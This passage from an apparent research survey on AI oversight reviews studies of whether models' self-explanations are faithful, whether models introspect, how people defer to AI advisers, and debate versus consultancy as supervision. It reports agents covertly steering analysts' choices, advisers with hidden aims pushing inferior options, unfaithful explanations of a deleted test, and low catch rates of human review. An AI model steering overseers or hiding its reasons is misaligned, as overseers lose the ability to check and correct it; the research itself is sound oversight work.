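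The men die in both versions, so it looks as if the victims' sex decided the outcome and the model left this out of its explanation. However, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models routinely hide their use of sensitive traits. When models predicted someone's income, changes in education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, but changes in sex, race or age did not. The models may simply be poor at describing how they weigh the details that matter most to the task.

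Results also varied widely by subject, with an average NSG of 43% for diabetes questions and only 6% for moral dilemmas. An overseer who knew only the overall average would badly overestimate how useful the explanations were for moral dilemmas.

### When people do the predicting

The predictors in that study were all models, while an overseer is often a person. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both models and people. They showed 28 participants a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. For example, the first question might ask whether all birds fly and the follow-up whether some birds do. The participants guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

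Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%, although the questions were too different from Mayne and colleagues' for a strict comparison. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase could come from seeing the same problem twice, but the explanations plainly left people feeling much better informed than they were.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the follow-up question directly involved. They did harm when they contained a persuasive detail that did not affect the model's next answer. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

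Models playing the same role gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. Hong and Roth's sample is small and GPT-4 is an old model, so the two-point gain for people is rough. Even so, model predictors seem to be poor stand-ins for human overseers, and studies that use only models may well overstate how much a person would learn.

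### Explaining behaviour that nobody expected

Overseers rarely need a model to explain a routine classification. They ask for an explanation when it does something odd, and the evidence on how well models explain themselves is worse in those cases.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated investigator that reads a model's responses to real user prompts and looks for unexpected behaviour. When it finds some, it edits the prompt, reruns the model many times and checks whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining code that produced random numbers from 2 to 11, but it gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two settings named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled Gemma about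 what the code did.

The researchers then asked two Qwen models to explain their own odd behaviour. Five predictor models read these explanations and predicted which edits would change the behaviour, but did no better than with the transcript alone. After the researchers trained the Qwen models on the investigator's findings, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

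Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A long prompt contains far more possible causes of a model's behaviour than a table of patient details, where an explanation only has to pick out the right items from a fixed list. The overnight deletion of a test is more like Karvonen and colleagues' cases than a heart-disease record, so their result is the better guide to how much the engineer should expect from the agent's explanation.

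### Training models on the results of experiments

If models explain themselves badly by default, perhaps they can learn. The obvious difficulty is finding correct explanations to train on. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got theirs from interpretability experiments, and trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- What does a particular pattern of internal activity represent? One pattern might be active whenever the text mentions a city.
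- What happens if someone replaces part of that activity? While a model is completing "Paris is the capital of", researchers can insert activity from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes to Italy.
- Would the model have answered a multiple-choice question differently without a hint in the prompt?

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 0.4% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, far less often than the answer actually changed. After training, it correctly predicted both whether its answer would change and what the new answer would be in 63% of cases. On the second kind of question, its score rose from 5% to 64%.

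The models were also often better at explaining themselves than other models were at explaining them. Llama-3.1-8B described its own internal activity better than Llama-3.1-70B did, though the 70B model is nearly nine times larger. On ordinary web text, the small model's descriptions scored 50 out of 100 for predicting the real activity. The large model's descriptions scored 13, or 34 if the researchers first trained it to translate the small model's activity into its own terms. With that training, the large model matched the small one on one of the other tests.

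A model's advantage in explaining its own activity may come mostly from similarity rather than self-knowledge. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B with the same design, explained Llama-3.1-8B's activity about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. More generally, Li and colleagues found that the best explainers were the models whose internal activity most resembled the target's. An overseer therefore faces an awkward choice, because the models best able to explain the overseen model are also the most likely to share its blind spots.

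A more capable model can also explain a weaker model's behaviour more accurately than the weaker model can. On the questions about hints, Qwen3-8B was completely right about a Llama model 33% of the time, while the Llama model was completely right about itself only 18% of the time.

Belinda Li describes a further problem with training on explanations in *Introspective Interpretability*. The training can change how the model behaves, and the explanations it learned may then fit only the model it used to be. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen. They trained models to explain an earlier version of themselves while penalising large changes in behaviour. The behaviour still shifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements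 of Reddit posts and 63% on whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old model better.

This is the most encouraging result on self-explanation so far, because it suggests that the trained models were doing more than repeating what they had learned in training. But all these tests check only whether a model can tell if removing a known cue would change an answer, not whether it can name a cause that nobody had thought of.

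### Do models look inward at all?

A model could explain its own behaviour well without privileged access to itself, by knowing what similar models tend to do. Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access by training two models on identical data about one of them. If the model learning about itself had privileged access, it should have done better than the other, but it did not, whichever model the data described. They used the same two models as Li and colleagues did for the questions about hints, and they aren't sure why the results differ. A model's advantage in explaining itself may be fragile, or it may need more training data to appear when the questions are as varied as those Karvonen and colleagues used.

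*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) also questions earlier evidence of introspection. In one kind of experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input text did as well as the models, so a model may not need to examine its own internal activity to succeed.

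In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether anyone had tampered with it. Claude models sometimes detected the insertion. Singh and colleagues repeated this with four open-weight models and added a condition in which they pushed the model towards a concept using only the prompt. The models often reported tampering here too. They seemed to detect that something was unusual without distinguishing a change in their internal activity from something in the prompt.

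Two surveys reflect the same disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed, and cites classic psychology experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that were shown not to have caused their choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts the detection of inserted concepts as the most direct evidence for privileged access. As evidence against it, the survey cites a finding that models are no better at predicting their own temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) than at predicting other models'.

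Overseers don't need to settle this debate. An explanation drawn from general knowledge about models can still be right, but it is most likely to be wrong when the overseen model differs from other models in a way nobody has noticed. Overseers would particularly want to know about such a difference.

### One decision that matters

Someone who has to predict thousands of routine classifications should probably use the explanations, because removing a third of the errors is worth tolerating some misleading explanations.

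An overall gain in accuracy is less useful for a single high-stakes decision, because some explanations may make predictions worse. If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 cases in 100, they might have corrected ten wrong predictions and spoiled none, or corrected seventeen and spoiled seven. The NSG is 33% either way, and an overseer with a single explanation can't tell whether it is one that would spoil a correct prediction.

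A high-stakes case is also not a random draw from the cases researchers tested. It probably reached the overseer because the model did something unexpected, or because the stakes gave someone reason to doubt the model's account. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations that are faithful when a model has nothing to hide stay faithful when it does. They describe NSG as an average-case measure that may not give enough assurance for safety-critical use.

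An overseer can check a single explanation by turning it into a prediction. The engineer's agent said that it had removed redundant code. If that was the reason, it should keep a test that nothing else duplicates, even one that is hard to convert. The engineer can add such a test to a copy of the project and run the job again several times. If the agent deletes the test, redundancy was not the real reason, or at least not the whole reason. If the agent keeps it every time, the result supports the explanation, unless the agent recognised the rerun as a check. Such checks can be cheap. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one of their automated investigations at one or two dollars.

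Some explanations are harder to test. If a model behaved well because it suspected that someone was watching, an overseer may find no edit to the prompt that would reveal this. Karvonen and colleagues point out that self-explanations would be most valuable in cases like this, where no other method can check them. But they found that the explanations added nothing even in cases the researchers could check, which is a reason to give self-explanations little weight in cases they can't.

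## How people respond to a single AI adviser

How much an AI's explanation helps or harms also depends on how people form a judgement when one AI is advising them. An engineer might see through a misleading explanation or ignore an accurate one.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people who hand work to an agent usually assume they still make the important decisions themselves. In October 2026 the company published a randomised trial of that assumption, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent to work with and secretly set the agent's opinions by coin flip.

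### An analysis settled by coin flips

The analysts specialised in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to study data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members a paid advisory service, and its board wanted to expand the service only if it raised farm productivity by about 3 to 4%. The analysts had to estimate the effect and recommend whether to expand the service.

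On the way they faced four decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with the options for each:

- Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield per dollar spent.
- The analyst could compare how farms changed over time, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences.
- The estimate could cover the enrolled farms or the whole membership.
- Every farm could count equally, or bigger producers could count for more.

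A competent analyst could defend either option for each decision. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, each decision could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to put it on either side of the board's threshold.

For each decision, a coin flip picked an option and a hidden instruction told the agent to argue for it. The agent had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

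The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When the agent disagreed with an analyst who had already taken a side, the analyst switched 60% of the time, as Cornelißen reported in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

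A fifth coin flip set which final recommendation the agent favoured. It moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069). The earlier decisions seem to have mattered more. In an unplanned analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

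Afterwards, the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and just over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. A model's explanation of its own choices would count as unfaithful if it left out such a strong influence. But the analysts were asked why their choices were sound, and people can answer that without naming everyone who advised them.

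The agent made the best honest case for one option and rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other. Cornelißen adds that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, probably often before the analyst had formed one. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Just under a third had two years of experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Unlike real agents, the agent in the trial was instructed to take a side. When the researchers ran it without an assigned opinion, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so the instruction makes less difference than one might expect.

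### Why a defensible choice can still be a problem

Studies of overreliance on AI usually count how often people accept wrong recommendations. By that standard, the analysts made no mistake in following the agent, because neither option was wrong. Someone with no strong view on how to weight farms loses nothing by accepting a reasonable suggestion.

The agent also seems to have made the work better. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, and median times of 65 and 90 minutes respectively. The comparison is weak, though, because the 55% is six out of 11 people, and according to 新智元 those 11 had chosen to work without AI.

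In oversight, a person's approval is supposed to add something to the AI's own judgement. These analysts backed the agent's choice 86% of the time although a coin flip had determined it, so their backing was very little evidence that the option was the better one.

Suppose a company asks a researcher whether a new model deceives users too often to be safe to release, and the researcher works with an agent built on the same model. The researcher has to decide what counts as deception, which conversations to sample and whether to give serious cases more weight. An agent that consistently favoured the lenient option could bring the measured rate of deception under the company's threshold without saying anything false, so a reviewer who looked for errors would find none. The agent would resemble the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, who persuades by choosing the investigation, except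 that a human approves each of the agent's choices.

Using many analysts might not help. Analysts with different habits would make different choices, and the spread in their answers would show how much the results depended on those choices. But if they all worked with the same agent, they might agree closely and seem to have confirmed each other's results. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus and of the damage it could do to the independence of AI safety reviews.

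### Persuasion, deference and justified trust

People can end up agreeing with an AI for quite different reasons. Take the engineer who asks why a test has gone and then approves the deletion:

- **Persuasion:** the agent's arguments change the engineer's mind. The engineer now believes that the test was redundant and could defend the deletion to a colleague.
- **Deference:** the engineer adopts the agent's view without grounds for it, perhaps because the agent sounds sure or it is late in the day.
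- **Justified trust:** the engineer has good evidence, from somewhere other than the agent's own assurances, that the agent is reliable on this kind of question. Perhaps a colleague checked 200 of its past deletions and found 199 harmless.

A trusting engineer may be no better than a deferential one at explaining why this deletion is fine. The two differ in the evidence they have about the agent. A persuaded engineer has reasons that concern the deletion itself, but if the agent supplied all of them, they may be as one-sided as the arguments in the coin-flip trial.

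Experiments can partly separate the three. If people follow a bare answer as readily as one with arguments, the arguments probably didn't persuade them. If they follow wrong advice as readily as right advice, they aren't distinguishing good advice from bad, however reliable the adviser is overall. The coin-flip trial can't separate persuasion from deference, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". The analysts repeated the arguments, which suggests persuasion, but people also borrow arguments to justify a choice they made by default.

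### When people know the AI makes mistakes

The analysts had no warning about their agent's opinions, whereas Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told their participants that the AI was usually right but not always. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An overseer who thinks an AI is competent may believe its answer before checking anything.

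In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited online answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they made their own guess, questioned a GPT-3.5 model and then answered again. Each person got four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand.

The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. Random guessing would have got 50%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer by asking in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking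 for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

The second study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions for $17.50 each. They read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also had a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

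After roughly 16 hours of research each, people did about as well as they would have by copying GPT-4's answers. Both groups also became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. An internet search can give overseers independent evidence, since the model they oversee doesn't write or choose the results. But these participants read the results with GPT-4's answer already in mind, and many of the questions were probably too specialised for them to recognise the evidence against it.

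One change to the first study looked more promising. Some participants saw the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

### Why an earlier experiment looked better

In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, participants who used an unreliable chat model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on exam questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The higher scores may have come from many participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

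Deferring to the model only on questions the person can't answer works well if the person knows things that the model doesn't. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions, and the model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone would score 40% by guessing the rest. Together they would score 68%, because the person supplies 20% and the model gets 60% of the remaining 80%. If the model were right 95% of the time, they would score 96% together, one point more than the model alone.

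The gain is real, and overseers who know something the model doesn't should use it. But the strategy doesn't involve judging the model's answers, so it can't catch errors on subjects the overseer doesn't know. It also doesn't explain why Bowman and colleagues' participants did well on the reading questions, where people and models may have had different strengths.

A review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. When the people alone were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than either.

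### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations can help people reject wrong answers, but whether they do seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave university students visual puzzles, which involved finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

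In the first experiment, 27 students solved a visual puzzle alone, saw an AI's answer and then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. This increase is small, but it matches what Hong and Roth found when people read GPT-4's explanations.

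The second experiment compared different kinds of help on visual puzzles, with 20 students in each group and an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students who read written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, and students who saw the probability the AI gave each option corrected 38%. According to the revised paper, the differences in error correction between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The experiment may have been too small to show whether fluent explanations make errors harder to notice.

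On the logic problems, explanations helped. Students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and those who also read its explanation scored 72.5%, above the AI's 60%. The students who read explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and rejected more of its wrong ones.

| Task and kind of help | Agreed when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and Lojban, free questioning (Recchia and colleagues) | 82% | 38% |
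| Visual puzzles, written explanation (Cohen and colleagues) | 84% | 16% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities (Cohen and colleagues) | 76% | 38% |
| Logic problems, answer only (Cohen and colleagues) | 63% | 28% |
| Logic problems, written explanation (Cohen and colleagues) | 89% | 48% |

The 82% follows from Recchia and colleagues' overall scores. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because guessing is easier with two options than with several.

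Someone who copied every answer would score 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last. On Recchia and colleagues' questions, they would also have been right more often than the average participant. Copying a good enough AI makes sense if the only goal is to get the most answers right, but it is useless as oversight because an overseer who approves everything catches no errors. Even in the best of these experiments, people missed more than half of the errors.

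Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped with logic because the problem and the explanation were both in words, whereas the puzzles required students to translate words back into shapes. The experiments also used different models, which could explain the difference instead. If their suggestion is right, overseers should benefit most from explanations they can compare directly with the evidence. For example, when the agent says another test covers the same code, the engineer can open both files and compare them.

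### Experts with a faulty AI

Students and freelancers may defer because they know little about the subject. Experts do better, but their accuracy also drops when the AI is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

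Bad advice from people may be just as harmful. The same paper cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had.

In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a study of what happens when a previously reliable AI tool fails. According to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

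The AI was always wrong in the last block, so physicians could answer correctly only by overriding it, which they did more often than not. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Apparently people can reject many of a tool's errors one by one without realising that the tool has failed. An overseer who never realises this has no reason to stop the model or have it retrained.

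Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This is a popular remedy for deference, and Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly suggest that agents ask for the user's opinion first. It did not help here. In the last block, the physicians who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With so few participants, the gap may be partly due to chance. The task was also artificial, the AI failed more abruptly than most real tools would, and 38% of the physicians were still in training.

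Other experiments also suggest that having a first opinion is not enough to keep people from deferring to an AI. Recchia and colleagues' participants all recorded a guess before consulting the model, and still deferred to it. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, when the AI disagreed with students, those least confident in their own answer switched to its answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. The confident students' greater resistance helps only if they had good reason to be confident.

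### When good advice outweighs bad

AI advice can improve decisions even when people can't tell the good advice from the bad. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians judged patients' conditions without an internal examination of the larynx, then reconsidered after seeing an AI's assessment of the patient's voice. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. They caught 75% of precancerous or malignant cases, up from 54%, but raised slightly more false alarms.

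The clinicians became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and they weren't clearly more likely to follow its correct advice than its incorrect advice. So the improvement seems to have come from the AI being right often enough, and little of it from the clinicians spotting its mistakes. Some of it may also have come from taking a second look, since there was no comparison group that reconsidered its judgements without the AI.

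*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports even better results from a trial in which pathologists read cases both with and without an AI. The AI's help turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 9.1% of the 5,264 assisted readings, and accuracy fell in 0.6%, a ratio of about 15 to 1.

A hospital with figures like these is justified in trusting the tool, because the figures come from comparing its results with known diagnoses. But a low rate of harm doesn't prove that the pathologists would catch the tool's errors, since harm stays rare whenever errors are rare. The heart-sound study also suggests that the staff might not notice if the tool later got worse.

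### Advisers with hidden aims

All these AIs made honest mistakes or, in the coin-flip trial, argued honestly for one side. An adviser could also steer people towards a worse choice on purpose. Sabour, Liu and colleagues published a test of this in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment.

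The 233 participants considered everyday financial or emotional problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one best option and three inferior ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same aim and also used established influence tactics.

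The two misaligned advisers raised people's odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points on financial problems and 20 on emotional ones. Adding the influence tactics did not reliably strengthen the effect, so an overseer who watched only for manipulative language could miss an equally harmful adviser that didn't use it.

Participants' satisfaction was also a poor warning that an adviser was misaligned. On financial problems, 97.5% called the neutral adviser helpful, and 86.8% said the same of the better-rated misaligned one. By Bayes' rule, a report that an adviser was helpful multiplies the odds that it was the neutral one by 97.5 ÷ 86.8, or about 1.12. On emotional problems the figures were 87.2% and 86.5%, so such a report was almost no evidence of which adviser the participant had used.

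Some participants did report, without being asked, that they suspected an ulterior motive. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money. Still, the participants could read every option themselves, while many overseers cannot review an agent's work that fully.

### How strong AI persuasion is

Researchers have studied political persuasion for longer, and AI does well at it. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

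*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a much less alarming result from an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

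Covert argument had a weak effect in the eight-week experiment, while hidden aims had large effects in the coin-flip trial and the *PNAS* experiment. Differences in design may explain this. In the latter two studies, only the aim was hidden. People had gone to the adviser about a particular decision, and it argued its case directly. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, and its users already had a view on the policy.

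An overseer who asks an agent whether a change is safe is much more like the people who sought advice on a decision. The eight-week result is reassuring about slow background influence on opinions people already hold, but less so about advice an overseer requests on a question they haven't yet thought through.

### Which of these people resemble overseers

None of these participants was deciding whether to release a frontier model. The coin-flip analysts were probably in the most similar position, because they were professionals using a coding agent on a long task with several judgement calls. They were new to farming, which may have made them easier to sway than an engineer who built the system under review. But even a senior engineer is unfamiliar with much of the code when an AI writes most of it.

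In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied twenty professionals in a similar position, who used one agent to complete a data-science test that a major US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less so they could break the task down and examine the agent's work.

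Expertise seems to have helped there, although it didn't reliably protect people in the coin-flip trial. This may be because an invalid solution contains an error that an expert can find, while a defensible choice doesn't. If so, more experienced reviewers would catch more of an agent's mistakes but might do little about its one-sided judgement calls.

Some figures come from actual, though very simple, oversight. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from a software vendor, cites Anthropic's data on people approving or rejecting Claude Code's commands before they run. Users approved 97% of requests. That may be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe, but in a trial with 1,053 paid testers, human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic published these numbers when it made automatic approval the default,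 so they supported a decision it had already made. Approving a command also takes seconds, and someone reviewing a major release should do better.

Clinicians resemble overseers in other ways, since they are accountable for their decisions and use the same tools repeatedly. But their cases usually have a right answer that someone can establish later, which isn't true of many judgements about a model's motives. The freelancers and students resemble overseers less, but the experiments on them used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure how many errors people missed. The studies of consumer choices and political opinions are the least similar to oversight.

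Unlike nearly all these participants, safety auditors have reason to suspect that the model might mislead them. This suspicion should lead them to reject more bad advice, but also more good advice unless they have some way to tell the two apart.

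## Consultancy and debate compared

One way to help overseers tell good advice from bad is to add a second AI that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by comparing two protocols. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer, and the judge decides after hearing only that AI. In debate, two AIs argue against each other, or one criticises the other's answer, before the judge decides.

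### One question, judged twice

Most of the experiments use questions with one right and one wrong answer. A consultancy usually runs like this:

1. The researchers give the consultant one of the two answers to defend, at random. The judge doesn't know whether it is the right one.
2. The consultant makes its case.
3. The judge asks a question and the consultant replies, for a few rounds.
4. The judge picks an answer.

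In a debate, the judge hears both sides:

1. The researchers give each debater one of the answers.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. Each responds to what the other wrote, usually for two or three rounds. In some versions the judge can ask questions too.
4. The judge picks an answer.

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the overnight conversion lost any of the old tests' checks. It did, because the deleted test checked that five wrong passwords would lock an account. The engineer has no time to read forty files and relies on short excerpts, which a program confirms are genuine.

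In the consultancy, the AI has to argue that nothing was lost. It quotes the log, which shows every test passing. The engineer asks why the login file shrank. The AI replies that the old file repeated the same set-up code several times, and quotes two identical blocks. The engineer can't think of anything else to ask and wrongly decides that nothing was lost.

In the debate, the first AI opens with the same log. The second AI quotes the old line that entered five wrong passwords and checked for a locked account. The first AI replies that another test covers locked accounts. The second AI quotes that test, which only checks the wording of the error message. The engineer correctly decides that the conversion lost a check.

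Every excerpt was genuine in both cases. In the consultancy, the engineer had to guess what was missing, whereas in the debate the opponent had a reason to point it out. But the debate worked in this example only because the opponent noticed the old line and the engineer understood why it mattered. The experiments try to find out whether real debaters and judges manage this.

### Why an opponent should help

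*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AIs that know more than their judges. Its central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, telling the truth should be a debater's best way to win, since its opponent would expose a lie. In the paper's version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. Later experiments mostly assigned the answers, so one debater had to argue for the wrong one.

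In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs advise someone choosing a holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A lone adviser promoting Alaska could have mentioned the passport problem and left out the express service. Stopping the debate early is also risky, because the traveller's best guess changes with almost every turn.

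A short debate can settle a large claim. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only check one number at a time. The AI must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range. If its total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The AI then divides that half in the same way, and they repeat this until, after 20 divisions, one number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a trillion numbers would take 40 divisions.

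Irving and colleagues compare debate with checking a single AI's answers, using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. They consider a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one AI's answers. It can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory however long the calculation takes, by judging a debate between perfect players.

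They present this as an analogy because real debaters are imperfect and human judges don't follow fixed rules. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they may not understand the point that decides a technical debate.

The judge in their own experiment was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Then two AIs that could see the whole image took turns choosing pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They couldn't fake any pixels. With this debate, the judge got 88.9% right. If the lying AI didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest AI won only 74.4% of the time.

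### Short debates, then hidden stories

The first tests with human judges were discouraging. They used QuALITY, a set of hard reading questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, supporting each answer with up to three excerpts. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They always had the story, and sometimes also had either the excerpts alone or the excerpts and the arguments. They did best with the excerpts alone.

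Perhaps the arguments failed because neither writer responded to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences weren't statistically significant, so the arguments may not have reduced accuracy, but they didn't help much.

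Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made several changes and got a better result. Their judges could see only the short passages of the story that the debaters quoted, which software marked as genuine. The debaters were people, mostly students from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. The judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy.

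*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the reasons Michael and colleagues gave for the difference from the earlier experiments: longer debates, judges who couldn't read the story, and judges who could ask questions. The experiments changed all of these at once, so they can't show which mattered most.

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Of the debates they got wrong, 46% involved an honest debater who left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

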